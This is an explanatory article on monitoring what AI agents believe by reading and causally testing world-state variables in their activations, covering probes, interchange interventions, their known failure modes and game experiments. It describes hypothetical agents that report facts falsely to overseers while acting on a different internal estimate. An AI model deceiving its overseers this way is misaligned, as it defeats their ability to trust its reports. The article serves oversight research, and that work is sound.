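# Monitoring what AI agents believe about their environment with causally validated world-state variables

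## What it means to read an agent's beliefs from its activations

Interpretability is AI research that tries to explain how neural networks work in terms people can understand. Some researchers look inside networks for world-state variables, which are quantities that represent facts about the network's surroundings, such as where a wall is or whether a door is locked. They can test a variable by changing it during a run and checking whether the network then acts as though the fact had changed. This matters for AI safety because a variable that passes the test might show what an AI system believes about its situation, regardless of what the system tells its overseers.

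An agent receives observations from an environment, chooses an action, and then receives new observations that depend partly on what it did. At any moment the environment has a true state, meaning all the facts about it, and the agent nearly always sees only part of that state. For example, suppose a robot has to carry a parcel through a door. If the door is locked, the robot must first fetch a key from a hook in another room. Its camera shows a closed door but not the bolt, so it has to infer the state of the lock from other evidence, such as a red light above the handle, a line in its instructions, or a push that failed a minute ago.

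*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) calls a variable observable if the agent has direct access to it when deciding, and latent if not. In one example, an AI answers questions about the weather from a station's instruments, but the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". Once a capable agent learns of the fault, it stops copying the gauge and relies on its prior expectations and the other readings, so it presumably has an internal estimate of the wind that differs from the gauge's reading. In another example, a drone streams its camera and laser-ranging data to a human operator who cannot interpret the laser data. The drone may therefore have much better guesses than the operator about the size and distance of obstacles, although both receive the same feeds. An overseer would like to read those guesses.

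### From activations to a probe

A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations. A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one a vector, which is a list of numbers. At every layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small network updates each vector separately (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). The model computes a probability for every possible next token from the last token's vector at the last layer.

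Each layer adds its result to the vector it received, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) puts its width at over 10,000 numbers per token in Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet. If a language model drives the robot, observations come in as tokens and commands go out as tokens, so any estimate of the lock's state has to pass through these vectors.

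A probe is a small separate model, trained to predict a fact from activations. The simplest useful kind is linear:

$$p(\text{locked} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $h$ is the vector of activations at one layer and one moment, $w$ holds one weight for each activation, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ converts the total, $w \cdot h + b$, to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose there are only two activations, with $h = (1.5, 0.5)$, $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -0.5$. The total is $3 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 2$, and $\sigma(2)$ is about 0.88, so the probe gives an 88% probability that the door is locked. To find $w$ and $b$, researchers run the robot through many rooms whose locks they set themselves, record $h$ each time, and adjust $w$ and $b$ until the predictions fit the known states of the locks. The probe's only input is $h$, so it doesn't use the prompt or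 the camera image directly. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this task to working out from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim.

The training labels record whether the door is locked, but the overseer wants the robot's estimate of whether it is locked. If the robot is right in every training example, the two always match, and the overseer can't tell from the data which one the probe reads. To find out, the overseer needs rooms where the robot is wrong, for example because someone left the red light on above an unlocked door. In that room, a probe that reads the robot's estimate should answer "locked" even though the door is unlocked.

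### Four things that can come apart

An agent's decoded belief is the value that a probe reads from a world-state variable, whether or not that value is correct. The agent's report is what it says about the same fact, in an answer or in its visible reasoning. The decoded belief, the report, the true state and the agent's action should be kept distinct.

| Robot's situation | True state | Decoded belief | Report | Action |
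|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and candid | locked | locked | "locked" | fetches the key |
| Wrong and candid | unlocked | locked | "locked" | fetches the key |
| Right, with a false report | locked | locked | "unlocked" | fetches the key |
| Wrong, with a true report | locked | unlocked | "locked" | goes straight to the door |

An overseer who could only compare reports with the facts would flag the candid robot that made a mistake and pass the robot in the last row, which perhaps repeated a line from its instructions while acting on a different estimate. Comparing each report with the decoded belief would instead pass the first robot and flag the second. A mismatch is a disagreement between the decoded belief and the report about the same fact at the same moment. Friedl and colleagues similarly define an honest agent as one that accurately reports its beliefs, so an honest agent can say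 false things.

An overseer who is unsure of an agent's goals cannot reliably infer its beliefs from its actions, because actions depend on both. The robot fetches the key in three of the four rows, and it might also fetch the key out of habit or because it needs it for a cupboard further on.

### When an internal state counts as a belief

Chalmers groups many philosophical accounts of what an internal state represents under two principles. Under the information principle, a state represents a locked door if it correlates with locked doors under the relevant conditions. Under the use principle, it does so if it drives further processing and behaviour that suit a locked door. Few philosophers now expect either principle alone to fully explain representation. Probes provide evidence about information, and interventions, which deliberately change the activations during a run, about use.

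Even a state that meets both principles may not be a belief. Chalmers points out that a system can hold the same proposition as a belief, a goal or a supposition, with very different results. If someone orders the robot to lock the door behind it, a pattern for "the door is locked" may be active because the robot is trying to make that true. A monitor that mistook this goal for a belief would record the door as locked before the robot had started to lock it.

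Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each standard is a matter of degree, and the better a representation meets them overall, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

Accuracy requires the decoded values to be mostly right on questions where one would expect the system to know the answer, because true beliefs should help explain why the system succeeds at its tasks. But a probe can easily be accurate by accident. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that scored well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". Their data contained no negated sentences, and when Levinstein and Herrmann added some, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The same problem would arise for the robot if the red light in its training rooms were on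 whenever the door was locked. A probe for the light would then score as well as a probe for the lock.

Coherence requires decoded beliefs to be consistent with each other. If "the door is locked" is decoded as 0.9, then "the door is not locked" should be about 0.1, and rewording a sentence should not change its number. Coherence can be tested without knowing the truth. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the probabilities decoded for the two should still sum to 1. Passing this test is only weak evidence that the decoded beliefs are the system's own, because many other things are coherent too. One of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples is what most Westerners believe.

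Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. Early evidence was mildly discouraging, since Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction in activation space which separates true statements from false ones can differ even between plain and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein are looking for a general mark of truth that a model could attach to any sentence, which is broader than a world-state variable. The standard for a single fact is more modest, because the variable only has to represent the lock in both dark and bright corridors, and both at the start of a long task and late in it.

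Use requires the system to draw on the representation when it decides what to do, as one draws on a belief. Probing alone cannot establish this, because information can be present in the activations without affecting anything downstream, so researchers have to intervene on the activations. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model choosing between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. If researchers push its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model then picks the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the representation. For the robot, researchers would set the lock variable to "unlocked" while the real door stays locked and the camera image stays the same. A robot that uses the variable should then leave the key on its hook and drive to the door.

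Interpreting such a test requires some knowledge of the system's goals. A model that aims to deceive people and one that aims to inform them both do better with true beliefs, but their outputs differ. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore think it is harder to check whether a model uses a representation of belief in general than whether it uses a representation of something like the position on a game board, where the right change in behaviour is clear. A belief about whether a door is locked is closer to the game-board case, provided one knows that the robot wants to get through the door.

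### The doubts about belief talk

Whether language models have beliefs at all is disputed. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, argued in 2022 that a bare language model does not really know anything, because all it does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the trained system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in many matters because doing so helped them reproduce. This reply answers Shanahan's argument but does not show that language models have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that if no internal representation meets their standards, talk of belief would probably not be very useful.

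Role-play is a harder problem for a monitor. Shanahan and colleagues later proposed that the behaviour of dialogue systems is best understood as playing a character, a view that *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) takes as one of its starting points. If a prompt casts a model as a night watchman who is sure the door is locked, a probe might decode the watchman's belief, and it is unclear whether the model has a different one. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, add that some prompts appear to change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers may still be honest. They suspect that in the worst case the facts about a current model do not determine what it believes.

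There is also evidence that the word "belief" is useful for describing models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 16 differently worded questions and decisions about each of 500 cases in three areas: testing patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments. They tested whether a single number per case, treated as the model's degree of belief, could predict held-out answers. For highly capable models, it ranked those answers correctly in roughly 80% to 95% of comparisons. It did much worse for weaker models. Because the number is inferred entirely from outputs, a model that told the same lie in all 16 answers would look perfectly coherent, so the method cannot replace reading activations.

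Chalmers proposes a way to do this work before the dispute is settled. His programme, propositional interpretability, explains a system by its attitudes, such as belief and desire, to propositions, such as "the door is locked". Where "belief" seems too strong, he substitutes generalised attitudes, which don't require a mind. A thermostat has these, since it represents the current temperature and acts to reach a target temperature. His long-term goal is a "thought log" that lists a system's important attitudes as they arise. For the robot, the log might record a credence of 0.9 that the door is locked, followed by the goal of holding the key. Monitoring needs only generalised attitudes. If changing the lock variable changes what the robot does about the door, the variable's value is worth knowing, whether or not the robot has a mind. The role-play problem remains, because the variable that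 drives a character's lines may or may not also drive the agent's actions.

### The monitoring proposal

Overseers already read the reasoning that many models write out before they act, but Chalmers notes that this text is often an inaccurate and incomplete record of the internal process. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, AISI says that developers also probe activations already, but it judges the newer oversight methods too immature to make up for what may be lost.

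Monitoring by world-state variables would take five steps:

1. Choose a fact that matters for safety and has a definite value, such as whether the door is locked.
2. Find its variable. Record activations in rooms where the state of the lock is known, fit a probe, and try it on new rooms, including some that mislead the robot.
3. Test the variable by intervention. Set it to "unlocked" and see whether the robot stops going for the key. Researchers often do this by copying in activations from another run, which makes it an interchange intervention. A variable that changes behaviour in the way the fact itself should is causally validated.
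4. Read the variable while the agent works, and log the decoded belief at each moment.
5. Compare the decoded belief with the agent's report on the same fact at the same moment, and send any mismatch to a person or a second system for review.

Someone must know the true state of the lock to fit the probe, but not to read the variable later. This makes the proposal relevant to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to tell us what it knows when we cannot check the answer. Overseers would fit and test the variable in rooms they control, then rely on it in places they cannot inspect. This works only if the variable still represents the lock there.

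## How an intervention tests a world-state variable, and what a pass leaves open

The monitoring proposal tests each variable by intervention because a probe can read information that the network never uses.

### Why an accurate probe is not enough

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a small example of such unused information. Their network takes a number $x$, computes three hidden activations and adds them up with fixed weights:

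$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

A probe on $h_1$ would recover $x$ without error, since $h_1$ is a copy of $x$. But $h_1$ has a weight of 0 in the output, so changing it has no effect on the output. Suppose $x$ stands for the state of the lock. A monitor that read $h_1$ would be right on every normal run. It would also still show the correct lock state if a fault corrupted $h_3$, the copy the robot acts on.

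A probe's score also reflects what the probe learned from its training labels. On some tasks, probes trained on randomly assigned labels have been about as accurate as probes trained on the real ones. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, propose a control for this. Their language model learned from short programs that steer a robot around an eight-by-eight grid, and they train a probe to recover the robot's intermediate states, which the training text never shows. They train a second probe on the same activations, but label them with the states that would result if the commands had other meanings. If these altered states are no harder to learn, a better score on the real states means that the language model supplied some of the information. The control can't show whether the language model uses that information.

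### One swap, step by step

To test for use, researchers first write their hypothesis about how the network decides as a causal model, which is a short list of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. For the robot, the model might have one inner variable, $L$, for the state of the lock, which is set by the evidence in the room. If $L$ is "locked", the robot fetches the key, and if $L$ is "unlocked", it drives to the door. The researchers also pick a place in the network where $L$ might be, such as one direction in the activations of a middle layer.

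An interchange intervention, which many papers call activation patching, then goes as follows:

1. Run the robot in a room where everything suggests that the door is locked. This is the base input. Record the activations, $h_{\text{base}}$. Left alone, the robot fetches the key.
2. Run it in a room where everything suggests that the door is unlocked. This is the source input. Record the activations at the same layer and moment, $h_{\text{source}}$.
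3. Run the base input again, but replace the part of the activations that is supposed to hold $L$ with the same part from the source run.
4. Make the same change in the causal model. With $L$ set to "unlocked" and everything else as in the base room, the model predicts that the robot will drive to the door.
5. Let the network finish its computation from the patched activations, and compare its action with the prediction.

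The patched activation in step 3 is

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + P\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

where $P$ is a projection onto a subspace. It keeps the part of a vector that lies in the subspace and discards the rest. If the subspace is a single direction $v$ of length 1, the formula becomes $h' = h_{\text{base}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}})\,v$.

This example again uses two activations, with $v = (0.8, -0.6)$, $h_{\text{base}} = (1.5, 0.5)$ and $h_{\text{source}} = (-0.4, 1.3)$. The base has the value 0.9 along $v$ and the source has −1.1, a difference of −2, so $h' = (1.5, 0.5) - 2 \times (0.8, -0.6) = (-0.1, 1.7)$. The patched vector now has the source's value of −1.1 along $v$. It still has the base's value of 1.3 at right angles to $v$, so the patch doesn't change whatever else the network stores there.

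Taking the new value from a real run has an advantage over inventing one, because the network does sometimes produce that value. But the network may never produce the combined vector $(-0.1, 1.7)$ in any room, and its response to activations that never occur in practice can be misleading.

The theory behind the test is called causal abstraction. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, state the ideal as an equation. Write $\mathcal{N}$ for the network, $\mathcal{H}$ for the hypothesis, $i$ for an intervention on the network, and $\tau$ for the translation from the network's states into the terms of the hypothesis. Then, for every input $x$ and every intervention $i$,

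$$\tau\big(\mathcal{N}_{i}(x)\big) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

On the left, we change the network, run it and translate the result, while on the right, we translate first and then make the matching change in the hypothesis. The two sides rarely agree in every case for real networks, so researchers report interchange-intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps after which the network does what the hypothesis predicts.

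### Finding the right direction

Early versions of the test looked for each variable in its own group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues show how this can fail, using a network that should answer "yes" only if two inputs are both 1. Its hidden activations are

$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

and it answers "yes" if $h_1 + h_2$ is above 1.8. It gets all four possible inputs right. An obvious hypothesis is that $h_1$ holds the first input and $h_2$ the second. Take $(0, 1)$ as the base and $(1, 1)$ as the source, and swap $h_1$. The first input should now count as 1, and the answer should be "yes". But the source's $h_1$ is 0.60 and the base's $h_2$ is 0.94, which add up to only 1.54, so the network answers "no".

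The problem is the choice of axes. The weights rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mixture of both. Rotating back by 20 degrees gives one axis that carries exactly the first input and another that carries exactly the second. Swapping along the first of these axes gives $h = (0.60, 1.28)$, whose entries add up to 1.88, and the network outputs "yes".

Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation automatically. Researchers choose a layer and decide how many dimensions the variable may occupy. Starting from an arbitrary rotation, the method rotates the base and source activations, swaps the chosen dimensions, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network. The score is the probability that the network then gives to the action the hypothesis predicts. Gradient descent, the usual procedure for training neural networks, adjusts the rotation to raise that probability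 over many base-source pairs, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The rotation and the choice of dimensions together form an alignment map, a function that specifies which part of the activations corresponds to which variable.

The method in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns how many dimensions the variable needs, so researchers don't have to set the number by hand. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the general form, in which an invertible function splits the activations into one subspace for each variable and a leftover subspace for activity that doesn't affect behaviour.

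Distributed alignment search can succeed completely. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to classify whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The natural method is to check whether each pair matches and then compare the two results. The search found a subspace for each result, with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%. No alignment that assigned each variable to a single group of neurons did better, and no alignment had to be assumed in advance.

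### The robot's test in numbers

Suppose researchers have used one set of rooms to fit a direction for the state of the lock, and now test it on 200 new pairs of rooms (the numbers are invented). In 100 pairs, the lock's state differs between the two rooms, so the swap should change what the robot does. In the other 100, the lock's state is the same, but the lighting, the colour of the door and the hook that holds the key all differ, so the swap should not change what the robot does.

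| Pairs | Correct result | Swaps | As predicted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock differs | action changes | 100 | 88 | 88% |
| Lock is the same | action stays the same | 100 | 97 | 97% |
| All pairs | | 200 | 185 | 92.5% |

The overall accuracy of 92.5% needs to be compared with a baseline. A direction with no effect on the robot would never change its action, so it would fail all 100 swaps in the first row, pass all 100 in the second, and score 50%. With 20 pairs in which the lock differs and 180 in which it is the same, that direction would score 90%. Because the overall score depends on the mix of pairs, the two rows must be reported separately.

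The second row tests for the opposite error, changing more than the lock's state. Copying every activation from the source room would probably change the robot's action whenever the lock differs, but it would also copy the key's location and send the robot to a hook that is empty in the base room. A score of 97% in the second row suggests that the direction encodes the lock's state and little else that matters in this test.

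### Any network can match any algorithm if the map is free

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations, which are linear maps. The definition of causal abstraction has no such limit, and it would be natural to allow more flexible maps in case a network stores the lock in a more complicated way. In July 2025, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map the test becomes empty. Any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network, for interventions that use values from real inputs, under five assumptions:

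- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always lead to different activations.
- At every layer, some activation vector exists that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons, in a suitable order, to fit the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the result holds because an unrestricted map can compute the algorithm itself. If every input produces a different activation vector, the map can identify the input from the vector and compute the values that the algorithm would assign. After a swap, it can supply an activation vector that leads the network to the required output. The network then seems to follow the algorithm, although the map does all of the algorithm's computation.

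The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The hypothesis had one inner variable for the order of the names. With flexible non-linear maps, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100% even on models with random weights. On a small network for the matching-pairs task, the most flexible map scored over 80% before the network was trained. The same method could therefore find a "lock variable" in a robot that had never learned about doors.

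The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the name task at around training step 3,000, and the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with its ability. An eight-layer non-linear map scored almost perfectly at every step, even before the model could solve the task. This result favours linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues have no formal argument for preferring them, and they note that even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network did on the task. Their dilemma is that a strict limit on the map may miss variables that the network stores in a non-linear way, but there is no principled rule for how far to relax it.

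Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but reply that a claim about what a network computes is always relative to a class of permitted maps. They argue that even a contrived map gives real control over the network, but explains little because it gives no information about new inputs. If a variable is part of how the network works, the same map should still find it when the inputs change. Sutter and colleagues' finding that a non-linear map failed on names absent from its training data supports this.

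A positive reason to use linear maps is that later layers can easily read information stored along a direction. Geiger, Harding and Icard list many studies that found causal variables in language models with linear maps, and they knew of no pretrained large language model with a causal variable stored non-linearly. But they cite small recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols in a clearly non-linear form, so the assumption of linear storage can fail.

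For monitoring, it seems right to accept that a linear search may miss the lock variable, because the overseers will then know that they have no reading. A flexible search could invent a variable and give them a false reading with a perfect score. Researchers can check for this by repeating the search on an untrained copy of the robot's network. If a lock variable passes there too, the search produced it.

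### The interpretability illusion

A linear direction can also pass for the wrong reason. In the three-unit network from the start of this section, $h_1$ copies the input but has no effect on the output. $h_2$ is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 on real inputs but would change the output if something set it to another value. Only $h_3$ carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues patch along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$:

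$$v = \left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}},\ \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}},\ 0\right)$$

Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5, so that $h_{\text{base}} = (1, 0, 1)$ and $h_{\text{source}} = (5, 0, 5)$. The patched activation is $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 5$. Swapping the input would give the same output, although the patch never touched $h_3$. The patch took the difference between the two runs from $h_1$ and changed the output through $h_2$. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the patch creates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

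They looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on the task of completing sentences with the right name. They used distributed alignment search to find one direction in the residual stream and another inside the MLP, a small network in the same layer. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes almost nothing to the task. At least three quarters of the dimensions inside it can't affect its output, so they removed the part of each direction that can't affect later computation and patched again.

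| What they patched | Fall in the model's preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The middle column shows the change in the gap between the model's scores for the two names, and a fall of 100% would close the gap. Swapping one direction in the MLP had a much larger effect than swapping the whole MLP, but removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of the effect. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect without its disconnected part.

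Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to both the check and the evidence. They apply the check to $h_3$, the direction in the three-unit network that Makelov and colleagues treat as genuine. Part of $h_3$ also counts as disconnected, because raising $h_3$ by 2 and lowering $h_2$ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. With that part removed, the swap from 1 to 5 gives an output of 1.8, a loss of 80% of the effect. Since the genuine direction fails the check too, failing it can't be a reliable sign of illusion. Makelov and colleagues had already noted that the roles in this small network are artificial, since rotating the hidden units makes the "illusory" direction the genuine one. They think the distinction is firmer in real models, where such a rotation would have to mix different components.

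Wu and colleagues read a flip rate of 4.2% in GPT-2 as a plain failure to find the variable, given that the model gets over 90% of these sentences right. They also criticise the preference measure, because a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% removes about half of the preference without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often share one signal, so three components with an effect of this size would flip the answer together. In a further experiment on factual recall, they had fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to learn to return the source's answer, and that a fair test fits the direction on many examples and tests it on different ones.

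The two sides agree more than the titles suggest. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, they got about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Both results favour searching in the residual stream and requiring a high rate of changed actions.

But the three-unit network poses a problem for monitors that the reply does not solve. A monitor reads the value along $v$, which follows $h_1$ on unpatched runs, while the network acts on $h_3$. The swap test alone wouldn't reveal this. It would help to check the monitor on unpatched runs in which the robot is wrong, such as those in rooms with a misleading red light. If the decoded belief matches the robot's action there, the monitor is more likely to be reading the copy the network acts on.

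### More than one explanation can pass

A perfect score doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. They wrote down two different algorithms for computing it and searched every set of neurons for each algorithm's inner variables. Both algorithms reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy, each in several places in the network. Méloux and colleagues suggest that one pragmatic response is to ask only that an explanation predict and control the network's behaviour.

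That may be enough for some purposes, but a monitor labels what it reads, and the label can be wrong. In a 2023 paper, Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word. A variable for "the first word implies the second", as "dog" implies "mammal", scored 100% on the intervention test. Closer inspection showed that the subspace held the identities of the two words separately and did not represent the relation between them. The robot's "lock" subspace could likewise hold the colour of the light and a line from the instructions, which a later layer combines.

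A more serious alternative is that the direction represents the robot's plan, such as "I am going to fetch the key", rather than its belief about the lock. Swapping it would then change the robot's action in every pair where the lock differs and leave the action alone where the lock is the same, so the direction would pass the 200-pair test perfectly. To tell a belief from a plan, researchers need situations in which the same belief leads to different actions. If the robot already holds the key, it should use the key when it believes the door is locked and push when it believes the door is unlocked. If its job is to check that the building is secure, it should raise the alarm when it believes the door is unlocked. Swapping a lock variable should produce the right change in each of these situations, while swapping a variable for fetching the key should not.

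### Finding the inputs on which a variable fails

In the robot's test, 12 of the 100 swaps that should have changed its action did not. These failures could be scattered at random or all come from dark corridors. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, May 2026) describes a method for telling these cases apart. It starts from the inputs that the network handles correctly and tries swaps between pairs of them. It then builds an interchangeability graph, in which each input is a point and a line joins two inputs if the swap works in both directions. The method searches this graph for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are joined. Finally, it trains a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to such a group.

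The first example, a GPT-2 Small model trained to compute "(A and B) or C", shows how a wrong hypothesis can get a middling score. At one point in the network, a variable for the final answer had an accuracy of about 78%. The graph showed that it worked mainly on inputs where "A and B" was false. On those inputs the answer equals C, so a variable that tracks only C can be mistaken for one that tracks the answer.

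In a second example, the language model Gemma-2-2B read ten short statements of the form "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer through a variable for the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of the pairs in the graph were joined. The variable worked for the first three statements and the last one, but failed for the six in between. Li and colleagues then trained classifiers to recognise the inputs on which the variable works. A classifier given only the position selected inputs on which 90% of the swaps succeeded. Another used features from a sparse autoencoder, a model trained without labels to split activations into many features, few of which are active at once. On the inputs it selected, 98% of the swaps succeeded.

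The third example, a subspace in Llama-3.1-8B for the language people speak in a given city, needs more caution. It scored 14.3% overall, but about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. When both cities in a pair have the same language, a correct swap changes nothing, so a direction with no effect would also pass, as in the second row of the robot's table. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace separates a few major languages and does not represent language in general.

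A monitor could use the classifier as a filter and give no reading for the lock in rooms where the variable is unlikely to work. But the method keeps only inputs that the network gets right, and an overseer cares a great deal about rooms where the robot is mistaken. Those rooms would need their own tests.

### How many swaps are enough

Even a fair test covers only a sample of the possible swaps. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, published in July 2026, sets out what one may infer from a sample. If researchers fix the number of independent swaps, $n$, in advance, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the true success rate lies within

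$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the measured one. For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05. With 100 swaps the margin is 13.6 percentage points, so the robot's 88% could really be as low as 74%. Because each swap either succeeds or fails, an exact binomial calculation is also possible, and it gives a narrower range of about 80% to 94%. To get the simple margin down to 5 points takes 738 swaps.

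These ranges hold only if the researchers choose $n$ before they start. In practice, people look at the results as they come in and stop when they are satisfied. Asiaee gives wider ranges that stay valid however often one looks. The simplest version has a margin of about 26 points after 100 swaps. In Asiaee's experiments, a version that adapts to how much the results vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer swaps to support the same claim.

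Choosing the best of many candidates also inflates its score. If researchers try 40 combinations of layer and moment and keep the best, they can correct for this by dividing $\delta$ by 40, which raises the margin for 100 swaps from 13.6 points to about 19. Testing the chosen combination on new pairs avoids the problem.

The answer also depends on the choice of swaps. In one experiment, Asiaee compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a simplified version that kept half of the units in one layer. The two versions agreed 99% of the time when each of those units had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. A score for the lock variable therefore means little without a description of the rooms and swaps used to compute it. Asiaee states that the method certifies the estimate but can't establish whether the hypothesis captures the network's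 real causal structure.

### What a monitor may say after a pass

Geiger, Harding and Icard set three conditions for saying that an internal state represents a fact. The state must carry information about the fact, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. The third condition makes monitoring worthwhile, and testing it requires rooms in which the robot is mistaken.

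Suppose the lock variable has passed on all three counts. It is a single direction in the residual stream that works in new rooms and for different tasks, and an untrained copy of the network has nothing like it. It also reads "locked" when a misleading light causes the robot to go and fetch the key. If the variable then reads "locked" in a similar room, we can infer that the robot is treating the door as locked and will probably act accordingly. We can infer this without knowing whether the door is locked, and regardless of what the robot says about it.

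When researchers wrote a new value into the variable, the robot's action changed 88% of the time. That figure doesn't establish how much confidence to place in a monitor, because a monitor only reads the variable. That confidence should depend on the share of normal runs, including the mistaken ones, in which the decoded belief fits what the robot does next.

The swaps don't show that this is the only place where the robot keeps track of the lock. Makelov and colleagues note that a swap can fail even when the variable is genuine, because the network may store the same fact elsewhere or other components may compensate when the patch changes the value. A second copy would matter most if the robot used it to answer questions. The 200 swaps tested what the robot does, so anyone comparing its beliefs with its reports should first test whether a swap also changes what it says.

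## What interventions have shown in board games, mazes and video games

The clearest successes with world-state variables come from small networks that play games or solve puzzles. Most of these experiments use a simpler intervention than the interchange swap. Researchers train a probe for a fact, push the activations towards a different value of it, and check whether the network's next move is consistent with the new value.

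### Editing the board in Othello

In Othello, two players, one with black discs and one with white, take turns placing a disc on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The list of moves so far therefore determines the whole board, but working out a disc's colour requires keeping track of every flip.

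Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from such lists. It has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move. The training data contained no rules or pictures of the board. After the model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy on data with no games that open at C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was 0.02%.

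Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" misclassified more than 20% of squares at every layer. A non-linear probe, a small neural network, misclassified only 1.7% at the best layer. The same kind of probe misclassified about a quarter of squares on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT, so its accuracy on the trained model depended on information learned in training.

Li and colleagues then chose one square, such as E6 with a white disc on it, and adjusted the model's activations until the probe classified the disc as black. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because those layers also draw on activations from earlier moves, which still encode the original board. In one example with a single edit, the next layer restored the disc's original colour.

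If the edited board has nine legal moves, the network's nine most likely moves should be those nine. Li and colleagues counted each illegal move included among them and each legal move left out as an error. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 on 1,000 boards that can occur in play, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach. The second result is especially strong because the network can't have memorised the right moves for boards that never occur.

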